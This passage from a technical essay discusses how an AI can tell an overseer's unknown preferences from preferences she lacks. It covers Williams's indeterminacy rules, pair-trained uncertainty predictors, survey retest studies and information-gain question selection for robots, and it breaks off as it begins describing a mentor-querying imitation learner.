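The right-hand box is ahead by a dollar whatever *v* is, so she doesn't need to find out which career she prefers. The argument that nothing favours the right-hand box also fails, because she can't be certain that full information would leave her without a preference. For example, if she prefers law by more than a dollar without knowing it, she would prefer the right-hand box's contents on tails.

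In the case of the raise, she could hesitate because she had no exact probabilities for her own preferences. The coin also removes this complication by making the chances exactly even, so any hidden preference for one career cancels out.

An experimenter could use the boxes as a partial test. Someone who understands the gamble and still thinks the dollar is no reason to take the right-hand box probably doesn't think she has a hidden preference. Most people would presumably take the dollar, but that shows much less, because people whose preferences have gaps can also find the argument from stochastic dominance convincing.

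### Choosing without a fact to find

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers how to act when a question has no settled answer. The main example is a person called Alpha, who is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, so changed that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about what happens to Alpha. For about $100 now, which Alpha would otherwise spend on a party, a broker will arrange for Omega to receive thousands. Williams assigns these values:

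| Choice | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 | −40 |

If the machine had a 50% chance of replacing Alpha with someone else, Alpha could use the averages and should invest. When it is indeterminate whether the machine replaces Alpha, Williams treats each column as a sharpening and doesn't average across them. Under a rule called Caprice, an act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse. A further rule, Randomize, has Alpha choose at random, with each act's chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. Williams develops a model on which acting this way would be rational, but doesn't try to prove that people should do so.

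The choice restricts what Alpha may do later. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers half the money back to cancel the deal. Accepting would leave Alpha with +5 or −95, in either case 5 worse than if it had refused at the start. To avoid such losses, Alpha must stop considering the sharpenings on which investing was wrong. On mind-making, the interpretation Williams finds most attractive, Alpha actually comes to believe that Omega will be Alpha, although the choice was arbitrary.

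The woman choosing a career needs a similar restriction. If she turns down law with the $500 raise to become a poet, and then gives up poetry for law without the raise, she is $500 a year worse off than she could have been, even though neither step goes against a preference she has.

Williams's approach also differs from averaging in how it treats compromises. In one of the paper's examples, doctors have a patient who is on the borderline between life and death. They can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. With some illustrative values:

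| Treatment | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Cheap | 8 | −1 | 3.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the patient is either definitely alive or definitely dead and the doctors don't know which, the cheap treatment has the highest average. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams forbids the cheap treatment because it isn't best on either sharpening.

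For the same reason, Alpha may choose at random but may not let a coin decide. Even with a small payment for flipping it, the coin would be worth 56 if Omega is Alpha and −94 if not, which is second best in both cases. This fits poorly with Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, in which some students paid for a coin flip, at least if those students had no preference between the lotteries.

The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out that the rules also seemed to forbid waiting, even when waiting is sensible. Suppose Alpha can earn a few dollars by waiting five minutes before choosing. If Alpha expects to choose at random later, waiting has the same values as the coin flip, even though Alpha gives up nothing by waiting and keeps both options open. Williams's mind-making answer is to assume on each sharpening that Alpha will later do what is best on that sharpening. Waiting is then best on both. But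 each sharpening then includes certainty about a choice that Alpha knows will be random.

### Conflicting values as indeterminacy

Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, extends this model to people whose values conflict. A donor can give to an arts charity, which would do 20 units of good for the arts, or to a homelessness charity, which would relieve 25 units of suffering. The overall value of a donation is

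*A* × (good for the arts) + (1 − *A*) × (suffering relieved),

but there is no fact about where *A* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, the homelessness charity is ahead by 15 to 8, and at 0.6, the arts charity is ahead by 12 to 10. A bonus worth one unit to the arts charity changes the scores to 15 against 9 and 13 against 10, so the conflict remains. This reproduces the small-improvement pattern without a hidden preference.

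A range of weights allows compromise again. Suppose a third charity provides 14 units of each good, so it scores 14 whatever *A* is. It is best for every weight above 0.44, and the homelessness charity is best below that. A donor who averages over the range has to pick the third charity. Under Caprice, the donor can pick either, and if all weights count equally, Randomize gives the third charity an 80% chance. In this model, the option with the highest average is always permissible, because it is also best at the average weight. Williams's ban on compromise therefore applies to the borderline patient, who can only be alive or dead, but not to every conflict of values.

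Under the model, taking the dollar is also the better choice in Hare's problem. For every way of trading pay against fulfilment, the right-hand box is better by the value of a dollar, just as it was for every possible hidden preference. Williams accepts this and so disagrees with Schoenfield. If Williams is right, the choice between the closed boxes is the same whether the preference is missing or unknown, and the difference matters only when the sharpenings rank different options highest.

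Chang objects to treating hard choices as indeterminate, because people could then settle them arbitrarily and they would not be hard. In one of Chang's examples, a person must sort a man with thinning hair as bald or not bald, and has no reason to agonise over it. Williams replies that nothing important depends on that answer. But if it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, and Alpha must decide whether Omega or a stranger does forced labour, tossing a coin seems callous. Alpha could still reasonably worry about having done wrong, even though no further fact would show which choice was right.

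An agent that chooses on someone's behalf can take the free dollar without knowing whether that person's preference is hidden or missing, because the dollar is worth taking under every weighting of their values. When the weightings favour different options, the agent needs to know which it is. Averaging makes sense if the weightings are guesses about a preference the person has, but if the person has none, the probabilities in the average describe nothing about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with vectors or intervals instead of single numbers. Vectors that keep pay and fulfilment separate would suit the woman better than intervals, because law with and without the raise would have overlapping intervals even though she clearly prefers the raise. The agent also can't simply apply Randomize for her. Williams lets an undecided person choose arbitrarily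 because she then makes up her own mind and sticks to the result. If an agent picked law at random for her, she would be as undecided as before.

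## Training a predictor on pairs of answers

Whether an AI should average over its overseer's possible preferences depends on how much of its uncertainty comes from not knowing a preference she does have. Predictors usually can't distinguish this from her having no settled view, because they are trained on logs with one answer to each question. Collecting two answers to each question solves much of the problem, but less of it when the same person gives both answers.

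### Why one answer per question isn't enough

Suppose the support system at the messaging company has a log of 1,000 deletion requests that it can't tell apart. The manager approved 500 and refused 500, so the system gives the next request a 50% chance of approval. She might have had a firm view on every request, based on details the system doesn't record, or she might have been undecided about all of them. The log looks the same either way, so no analysis of it can show which is true.

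Comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't show whether the system was ignorant of the manager's view or the manager had no settled view. A predictor is calibrated if the answer is yes for 70% of the questions to which it gives 70%, and likewise for every other figure. The system's 50% is calibrated in both cases.

Barber proved a more general result in 2020, which Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Experts Don't Cheat*. If no question comes up twice and we assume nothing about how the answers arise, any range that reliably contains the true probability of a yes must usually also contain the answer itself, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A range of 45% to 55% contains neither 0 nor 1, so no method can reliably narrow the manager's probability of saying yes to that range, even when it is 50%.

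Developers also can't get around this by training a model to report its ignorance honestly. Training reduces a loss, a score for how badly predictions fit the data. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, following a proof by Bengs and colleagues, that no loss computed from ordinary data guarantees an honest report, because the data contains answers but never the probabilities behind them, which the report would have to be compared with.

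The entropy formula that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty has the same problem. It starts from the AI's beliefs about the manager's answer distribution, and when the log has only one answer per question, those beliefs depend on assumptions that the AI can't test with the log.

### Letting the model see the first answer

Johnson and colleagues start from the observation that a student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper. Their method has three steps:

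1. Collect two independent answers to each question.
2. Train a model to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer.
3. For a new question, pick a possible answer *y*, show it to the model as if the overseer had given it, and see how much the model raises the probability of getting *y* again.

They call the increase "cheating". The epistemic variance of answer *y* is

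*V*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × [*p*(*y* again, given *y*) − *p*(*y*)].

This formula measures ignorance because it captures how much *q*, the manager's true probability of saying yes, varies across questions that the model can't tell apart. Over those questions, the chance of one yes is the average of *q*, and the chance of two yeses is the average of *q*². The formula therefore equals E[*q*²] − E[*q*]², which is the variance of *q*. If *q* is the same for all the questions, *V* is zero and the model has nothing left to learn about her answer distribution.

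A yes-or-no answer has a total variance of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. The aleatoric variance is this total minus the epistemic variance.

| Chance of a second yes after a yes | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Manager who fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 0.25 | Flips a coin on every request |
| 1.0 | 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.25 | 0 | Has a firm view on every request |
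| 0.8 | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15 | 0.10 | Is firm on 60% of requests and flips a coin on 40% |

If the manager had answered each of the 1,000 requests twice, the log would show whether the answers came from coin flips or firm views. With coin flips, about 250 requests would have two yeses, 250 two noes, and 500 one of each. With firm views, 500 would have two yeses and 500 two noes. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about X-rays. When a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast, a second doctor's opinion on each scan shows whether the scans are ambiguous or the model can't read them.

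These figures are variances, while the earlier decomposition was in bits. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the right measure depends on how the decision-maker scores errors. Squared error gives variance, and the usual logarithmic score for probabilities gives entropy.

### What the theorem guarantees

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated when it predicts pairs, its single predictions and epistemic variances are right on average. Among questions that the model treats alike, the average of the overseer's true probabilities equals the model's prediction, and the average squared difference between those probabilities and the prediction equals the epistemic variance, *V*.

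If the model outputs a *V* of 0.0005, for example, then for at least 95% of such questions the true probability lies within 0.1 of the prediction. If *V* is 0.15, the same bound is wider than the range from 0 to 1, so it rules out no value.

The theorem needs no assumption about how the overseer decides, but it does need several others:

- The two answers are independent draws from the same answer distribution.
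- The model is calibrated on pairs. If it gives "yes, then yes" a 40% chance for some group of questions, 40% of them do get two yeses.
- New questions come from the same mix as the training questions. The first request about a dead customer breaks this condition if every earlier request was about a living one.
- Nobody picks out questions using information that the model lacks.

For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues can relax the second condition by testing the model on pairs it hasn't seen and widening its ranges to match the errors. Their illustration uses a million such pairs, far more than one manager could supply.

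### Images, digits of pi and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, such as cat or truck, and the aim was to predict what share of people would choose each category. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with its actual squared error, both summed over the categories. In the harder version, the researchers scrambled the middle of each photograph and added random subcategories.

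| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks, disagreement taken as ignorance | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network, all uncertainty taken as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Better-calibrated network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

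The best pair-trained network was also as accurate as the eight networks together, at 94.9%. The eight networks' error nearly tripled on the harder pictures, but their disagreement with each other did not increase, because they all failed in similar ways. An AI that queries its overseer only when its models disagree could likewise fail to ask when its models are all wrong in similar ways.

A second test used full sentences as answers. The researchers trained a model on true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". Early digits came up far more often than late ones. They divided the probability of a statement by its probability after the model had been shown it once, and called this ratio the model's confidence. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, confidence was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.094 for a sentence that spelled out "seven". These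 are close to the one-in-two and one-in-ten chances of guessing right. For digit 236, which it had learned, confidence was near 1, even though the model could phrase the answer in many ways.

So the method can ignore harmless variety in an overseer's phrasing, but it fails on some garbled sentences. One got a confidence of about 4,900, although a calibrated model's confidence cannot exceed 1. Johnson and colleagues therefore discard answers whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction.

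Their navigation test comes closest to an AI that imitates an overseer. An agent has to cross a frozen lake to reach a goal, and one patch of the ice is unsafe. The experts always know where the patch is and avoid it. The model learns from pairs of expert routes but can see the patch in only half the examples. A plain imitator would learn to cross at random when it can't see the patch.

Johnson and colleagues let the model take a route only if the route's confidence was within 0.05 of 1. When the patch was visible, the most likely route that passed this test crossed the lake. When the patch was hidden, only routes around the lake passed. Suppose a hidden patch is equally likely to be on any of nine squares, and a route crosses three of them. If experts take this route equally often whenever it is safe, its confidence is 2/3, well below the limit, because there is a 1/3 chance that the patch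 is on the route and no expert would take it. The test also rejected a few safe routes when the patch was visible. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept and show sampled routes, but don't report a failure rate.

The method worked here because the patch was in the same place for both expert routes in a pair. If the patch had moved between them, seeing the first route would not have helped the model predict the second, so its confidence would have been 1 and it would have crossed the ice. The method can treat uncertainty about something as ignorance only if that thing stays fixed between the two answers; otherwise the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

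If the manager's answer depends on whether a request opens with grief or privacy, and the predictor doesn't see the opening, the messaging company can either use the same opening for both answers in a pair or pick one at random for each answer. With the same opening, the answers always match, and *V* is 0.25. With random openings, they match half the time, and *V* is zero. The drop in *V* measures how much of her apparent view comes from the wording.

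### More than two answers

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to any number of answers per question without retraining the predictor. They group questions that the predictor scores alike, collect *k* answers to a sample of questions from each group, and record how often each combination of answers occurs. Two answers per question are enough to estimate the aleatoric variance, but estimating entropy takes more. The guaranteed bound on the error in estimating the full spread of answer distributions within a group shrinks with the square root of *k*, so halving it takes four times as many answers. On CIFAR-10H, their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving as the number of labels per picture rose well beyond two.

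Extra answers would also help separate noise from indecision, as a fourth interview would have in the dispute between Converse and Achen. The chance of 0.8 in the earlier table would be the same if the manager had a firm view on every request but misreported it 11.3% of the time. If she answered each request four times, her answers would then split two and two on 6% of requests, compared with 15% if she flipped a coin on 40% of them. If her error rate also varied from request to request, even this difference could disappear.

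*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes another test of whether a model's reported ignorance is reliable. The model passes if, among questions on which it reports the same full range of beliefs, the average belief matches the share of yes answers. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, but it has Barber's problem because it uses only one answer per question. Suppose a model believes that each coin in a box has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds, when every coin is actually fair. Half the tosses come up heads, as the average belief predicts, so the model passes even though it has mistaken chance for its own ignorance. Tossing each coin twice would reveal the error, because the two results would sometimes differ.

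### Two people, or one person twice

The labels in CIFAR-10H came from different people, so the aleatoric part measures disagreement between people. If half of them firmly see a cat and half firmly see a dog, two random labels match half the time and *V* is zero, although nobody is undecided. The company would have the same problem if one manager always deleted and another always kept. If the pairs mixed their answers, the system would seem to have nothing left to learn, even though it could predict the answer by checking which manager was on duty.

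Recent tests on human judgments also compare models with groups. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) has models predict the share *p* of people who would give a text a certain label, then compares the predicted variance, *p*(1 − *p*), with the variance in people's actual labels. It scores how well a model ranks texts by disagreement separately from how well it predicts the amount, because a model can rank the texts correctly and still underestimate the disagreement on all of them. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study by Ni and colleagues, who found that language models generally predict disagreement poorly.

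*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide human coders. Disagreement between models can therefore mean that a text is ambiguous, not that the models lack knowledge. Together with the CIFAR-10H result, this means an AI can't conclude that it is ignorant because models disagree, or that it isn't because they agree. None of these tests shows how the paired method would work on repeated answers from one overseer.

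To learn about one manager, the company would have to ask her twice, and her two answers wouldn't be independent. She may remember her first answer and repeat it, or she may have made up her mind while giving it. Either way, an undecided manager gives matching answers, just as she would if she had already held a view that the AI didn't know.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the paired method from categories to numerical measurements, such as readings from a wind tunnel, and measures ignorance by the covariance between the two predicted answers. It proves that in the extreme case, where the second answer in the training data is a copy of the first, this covariance equals the total uncertainty, so all the variation is counted as ignorance.

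The same reasoning covers partial copying. Suppose the manager repeats her first answer outright with probability *m* and otherwise answers afresh. Then

measured *V* = true *V* + *m* × (aleatoric variance).

If she is undecided about every request, the true *V* is zero and the aleatoric variance is 0.25. With *m* = 0.6, the measured *V* is 0.15, the same as for the manager in the table who has firm views on 60% of requests. With *m* = 1, it is 0.25, as if she had a firm view on everything.

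When the overseer repeats her first answer from memory, the measured value can only go up, so a low result is more trustworthy than a high one. If her first answer doesn't make her second easier to predict, the AI has probably learned about as much as it can about how she answers that kind of request. A high result could mean either that she has views the AI should ask about or that she remembers her first answer.

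A longer delay between the two answers weakens memory, but it also gives her time to change her mind, and a real change looks like aleatoric uncertainty. Delay doesn't help if the first query made her form a view. The company could test for this by randomizing the first query's opening and wording the second query neutrally. If she had a settled view all along, the first opening should have no effect on her second answer. If she approves more often weeks later when the first query opened with grief, the first query influenced the view she gave in her second answer.

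Deliberately varying answers can have the opposite effect to remembering them. A manager who wants to grant half the requests may refuse one because she approved it last time. If a yes lowers the chance of a second yes from 0.5 to 0.2, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15. A variance can't be negative, so this result would show that her answers depend on each other. But Johnson and colleagues saw negative values as a sign of a poorly fitted model and penalized them slightly in training. For a single overseer, that penalty could hide evidence that she varies her answers on purpose.

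If she instead tosses a coin each time, the AI won't be able to tell her from an undecided manager who answers at random, even after many repetitions, so it would still have to ask whether she wants variety.

### Consistency as a limit on prediction

A coarser method compares how often a predictor matches a person's answers with how often the person matches their own when asked again, without dividing the uncertainty about each question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this in a study since revised as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. They gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

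*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the original version's well-known 85% result is a share of this kind of self-agreement, not a raw accuracy. The revised version uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives raw accuracies on 150 questions. The last column shows these accuracies divided by 79.5%.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
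| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Language model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |

A score of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. The comparison is more useful for finding large gaps. In games played for real money, people's choices in the two sessions correlated at 0.90, while models given interviews or surveys predicted them with correlations of only 0.45 to 0.50. Instability in people's choices can't explain a gap that large, so the models were missing something stable about how people play.

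A predictor's accuracy can exceed the overseer's self-agreement. An overseer who says yes 80% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A predictor that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, which is 118% of her self-agreement. If she instead answers by flipping a coin, she agrees with herself half the time and any guess is right half the time, so the predictor scores 100%. An AI can therefore score 100% on questions about which its overseer has no view.

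The average also doesn't show how instability is spread over questions. Imagine a survey of yes-or-no questions with the same 79.5% agreement. People might have firm views on 59% of the questions and flip a coin on the other 41%, in which case the best possible predictor would be right 79.5% of the time. Or they might have a usual answer to every question and give the opposite one 11.6% of the time, in which case the best possible predictor would be right 88.4% of the time. Park and colleagues call the retest a benchmark for aleatory uncertainty, but they also list measurement error, people's own uncertainty and real change among the reasons for unstable answers.

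Separate rates for each question would be better. The two-week results agreed fairly well with older estimates of how reliable 131 of the questions are (r = 0.68), so some questions get less stable answers than others. Researchers could also train a pair predictor on the two sessions, which contain nearly 158,000 pairs of answers, each from one person. They could use it to check whether certain kinds of people are unstable on certain kinds of questions, though memory and newly formed views would still inflate its estimate of ignorance.

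The repeat rate for a single question is still an average over people. If 80% of participants repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question, it may be that 60% of all participants have a firm view and the other 40% answer at random. An AI that works for one of the 40% would be wrong to treat her answer as 80% reliable, since she would repeat it only half the time.

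## A robot that asks questions its user can answer

Asking an overseer the same question twice shows how unpredictable her answer is, but only after she has answered. An AI choosing its next question needs to estimate this beforehand. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) developed a way for robots to do this. The robot estimates how unsure it is about the user's answer and how unsure the user will be, then picks questions for which its own uncertainty is high and the user's is low.

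The robot is trying to learn how a user wants it to move. It shows two movements, such as two ways of driving past another car, and the user picks one. Each movement ξ has a list of measured features Φ(ξ), which for the car are its distance from the middle of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from the other car. The movement's value to the user is

*R*(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ),

where ω is a list of weights for how much each feature matters to that user. The robot starts with a probability for every possible set of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. It assumes that the user picks the first movement with probability

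exp(*R*(ξ₁)) / (exp(*R*(ξ₁)) + exp(*R*(ξ₂))).

This is Boltzmann rationality again. A movement that is 3 units better gets 95%.

### Why the least predictable answer is the wrong target

Suppose the robot has to learn how fast its user would like it to reach for a plate, and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. A correct answer to "4.9 or 5.1?" would rule out half of that range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

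An older rule called volume removal leads to questions like this. If *p* is the robot's probability that the user will pick the first option, the rule chooses the question with the highest value of

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)².

This is largest, at ½, when *p* = ½. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same movement twice is therefore an optimal question under the rule. The user picks each copy half the time whatever their weights are, so the answer is as unpredictable as possible and the robot learns nothing from it. The researchers explain that the rule had still worked in practice because the software searching for the best question usually settled on one that scored lower under the rule but was more informative.

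Their replacement chooses the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E_ω[H(answer | ω)].

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the user's uncertainty given a particular set of weights, averaged over the weights the robot considers possible. The expression is the entropy formula that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, rearranged to give the epistemic part.

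The table gives some examples in bits. Its figures for the two questions about speed depend on the assumption that a speed loses one unit of value for every metre per second it differs from the user's favourite.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same movement twice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2 or 8 metres per second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
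| A question that splits users cleanly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A question that all users answer alike | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first four questions the same score, while information gain scores "2 or 8?" about a hundred times higher than "4.9 or 5.1?".

The robot calculates the user's uncertainty from the choice formula. An AI that estimated epistemic variance from paired answers would measure it instead. If the formula is wrong about why people hesitate, the robot will be wrong about which questions they can answer.

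### An "about equal" button

Bıyık and colleagues also let users say that two movements are about equal. They add a threshold δ for the smallest difference a user notices. The probability of picking movement 1 becomes

1 / (1 + exp(δ + *R*(ξ₂) − *R*(ξ₁))),

likewise for movement 2, and "about equal" gets the rest. With δ = 1, the value in their experiments, a user presses the button 46% of the time when the movements are equally good and 10% of the time when one is 3 units better.

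The robot treats "about equal" as evidence that the user's weights put the movements close together. That would be a mistake for someone with a preference gap, like the woman choosing between law and poetry. The robot can learn the threshold δ from a user's answers, but a single threshold for all pairs can't represent someone who notices a small raise only when comparing two law jobs. A designer could check for this by estimating one threshold for pairs that differ in a single feature and another for pairs whose features conflict. A much higher threshold for the conflicting pairs would suggest a gap, or at least that the user finds such comparisons hard.

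### When to stop asking

Answering a question takes the user time or effort. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a cost *c*(*Q*), measured in the same units as information, from the information each question *Q* is expected to yield. The robot stops asking when the result is negative for every remaining question. For example, if each question has a cost of 0.1 bits and none is expected to yield more than 0.08 bits, the robot stops.

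They prove that this is the best time to stop. The proof relies on the fact that a list of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if asked now. So if no single question yields enough information to justify asking it, no list of questions does either.

But the proof only covers a robot that fixes its list of questions in advance. A robot could instead choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose a user cares about either speed or noise, with equal probability, and answers at random about the other one. "Faster or slower?" yields half a bit and costs 0.6. "Do you care about speed or noise?" yields one bit and costs 1.1. Neither is worth asking alone, so the robot would stop. But if it first asked which one the user cares about, it would know which comparison to ask about next, and would get two bits in total for a cost of 1.7.

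The 2019 paper guaranteed that choosing the best question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) says that information gain offers no such guarantee, because it lacks the property needed when questions depend on earlier answers. The paper keeps the stopping rule and its proof. The rule is still sensible, but it can end the questioning too early when one answer would show which question to ask next.

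### Simulated users and real ones

The researchers compared the two rules on four tasks: an abstract mathematical system, the driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past an obstacle. They simulated 100 users with random weights, who answered according to the choice formula. An answer was wrong if it picked the movement with the lower value.

| Average per simulated user | Abstract system | Driving | Tossing | Reaching |
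|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, volume removal | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Wrong answers, information gain | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers with the button, volume removal | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Wrong answers with the button, information gain | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| "About equal" answers, volume removal | 11.4 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| "About equal" answers, information gain | 6.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

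The robot also learned the weights faster with information gain on every task, with or without the button. But information gain's questions were only slightly easier than random ones, so most of the difference in difficulty comes from the older rule choosing hard questions. These users answered exactly as the robot assumed they would, which real people may not.

In the user study, 15 people did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among these questions, though the difference was significant only for driving and tossing. On those two tasks, they then compared two movements, one based on the weights learned from each rule, and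 preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

Before the questions began, the researchers asked participants to rank the features, to encourage them to be consistent. This probably helped the robot, but it may also have given some people priorities they didn't have before. The study therefore provides little evidence about users who start without a settled view.

### Later work on easier questions

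Bıyık's early experiments used a handful of weights. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, applied information gain to neural networks, using five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks. Information gain did best overall, followed by choosing the question on which sampled networks disagreed most, and then the question whose answer was least predictable. But information gain clearly beat random questions for only three of the five estimation methods. With labels from real people recruited online, it beat random questions for none of the five. Zhou and Biyik suspect this happened because the labellers had different preferences. Labellers with no settled view could have had the same effect.

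Two methods select pairs that people can easily tell apart. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to recognise which movements people clearly distinguish, and *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs with visibly different motion. This deals with options that are too similar, such as "4.9 or 5.1?", but very different options, such as law and poetry, can also be hard to choose between.

A robot can also tell the user what to pay attention to. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu consider a robot that watches a user's demonstrations and detects which features the user neglected, such as how close a coffee mug comes to a person. It then asks about those features and names them. In a study with 12 people, explaining the questions this way made them easier (p = 0.002) and improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001). But the experimenters had told participants what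 to aim for and shown them examples, so the robot was learning an assigned preference. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

That participant had noticed a real problem. In simulations where the user had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse. The robot was learning about that feature without learning how to balance it against the other features. Questions about a single feature are easy to answer partly because they leave out trade-offs, where people are most likely to lack a settled view.

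Rewarding information gain can also train AI assistants to ask better questions in words. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a language model when the user's reply raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. On simulated retail and airline requests, the trained model raised an agent's average success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. It asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The simulated user always had a fixed goal, so the training included no undecided users.

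Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey point out in *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) that questions that inform the robot may also seem arbitrary and misleading to the person answering them. For example, a user who keeps getting questions about speed may conclude that the robot has learned nothing about speed.

### When the user has no fixed weights

In all these models, the user has fixed weights or a fixed goal. Under the choice formula, a question can be hard only because the two options have nearly the same value. Bıyık and colleagues say that their approach is limited by the accuracy of its model of the human, and it would fail for an undecided overseer because the model gives the overseer fixed weights or a fixed goal.

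Suppose the support system at the messaging company used information gain to choose its queries. There are strong reasons both for deleting a dead customer's messages and for keeping them. Weights that put the family first strongly favour deletion, while weights that put privacy first strongly favour keeping the messages. The system would predict that the manager could answer easily whichever weights she had, so the question would score close to one bit. It would therefore avoid asking about near ties but would ask this question, which she can't settle because her values conflict.

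She might then say yes because the message opened with the family's grief. The system would rule out the weights that put privacy first and become almost certain that she would say yes again. Repeating the question would now have an information gain of about zero, so the system would never find out that she might have said no.

If the system did repeat the question 100 times and got 50 of each answer, it would draw another wrong conclusion, that deleting and keeping are nearly tied. The formula would put the difference in their value at no more than about 0.4 units either way, with 95% confidence, so the system would choose whichever option had a one-unit advantage, such as lower storage costs. A manager with a preference gap would still be undecided despite that advantage.

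Designers could reduce the problem by having the system consider the possibility that she has no view. Suppose it gives this a 30% probability and expects her to answer at random if so. Otherwise, it expects a firm yes or a firm no with even odds. After one yes, it expects a second yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 85%. Its uncertainty about the second answer is 0.61 bits, of which 0.30 comes from the chance that she is answering at random. Repeating the question would therefore give it the other 0.31 bits as information about whether she has a view, so it would have a reason to check. It would still need to word the question differently or wait, since she may repeat an answer she remembers.

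Even if the support system correctly identified the questions the manager can't answer, it would still need a rule for handling those cases. A robot learning how to reach for a plate can ask about a different pair of movements, but the support system doesn't choose which families write in. Information gain doesn't provide the rule, because it only ranks questions by how much the system would learn from the answers. The system could, for example, keep the messages for now or help the manager form a view.

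## An imitator that asks its mentor when its models disagree

The messaging company's support system can decide each family's request itself or pass it to the manager. This makes the manager its mentor, an overseer whom an AI can ask to choose an action in its place. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an AI that learns to act as its mentor would and asks her to take over when it can't tell how she would act. Unlike the robot that looks for easy questions, this imitator chooses only whether to ask, not what to ask about.

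Earlier theory about imitation assumed that the AI's surroundings can restart, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, since a company can't restart its relationship with a client. Their imitator starts out ignorant and learns while it works, with no separate training period, and it can ask its mentor at any time.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

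The imitator has a list of models of the mentor. Each model gives a probability for every possible action, based on everything that has happened so far, and each starts with a prior probability of being the right one. At every step, the imitator does four things:

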